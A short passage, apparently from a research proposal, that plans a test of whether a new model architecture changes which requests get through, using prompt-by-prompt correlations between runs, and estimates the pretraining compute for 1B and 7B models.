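The prompt-by-prompt correlations provide a second test with no extra work. If two runs of the new architecture correlate at about 0.81 with each other and about 0.80 with runs of the old one, the architecture has little influence on which requests get through. A correlation of 0.6 between architectures would suggest a larger influence.

Pretraining would take most of the compute. For models with a billion weights, three runs of a conventional architecture already exist for each of 25 data recipes, so only the new architecture would need pretraining. For models with 7 billion weights, Chang and colleagues cite a set of repeated runs that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each. At that rate, three runs for each of two architectures would take about 90,000 GPU-hours, roughly a third of what the final training of Olmo 3 7B took, although the types of GPU may differ and the repeated runs presumably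 used far less text.
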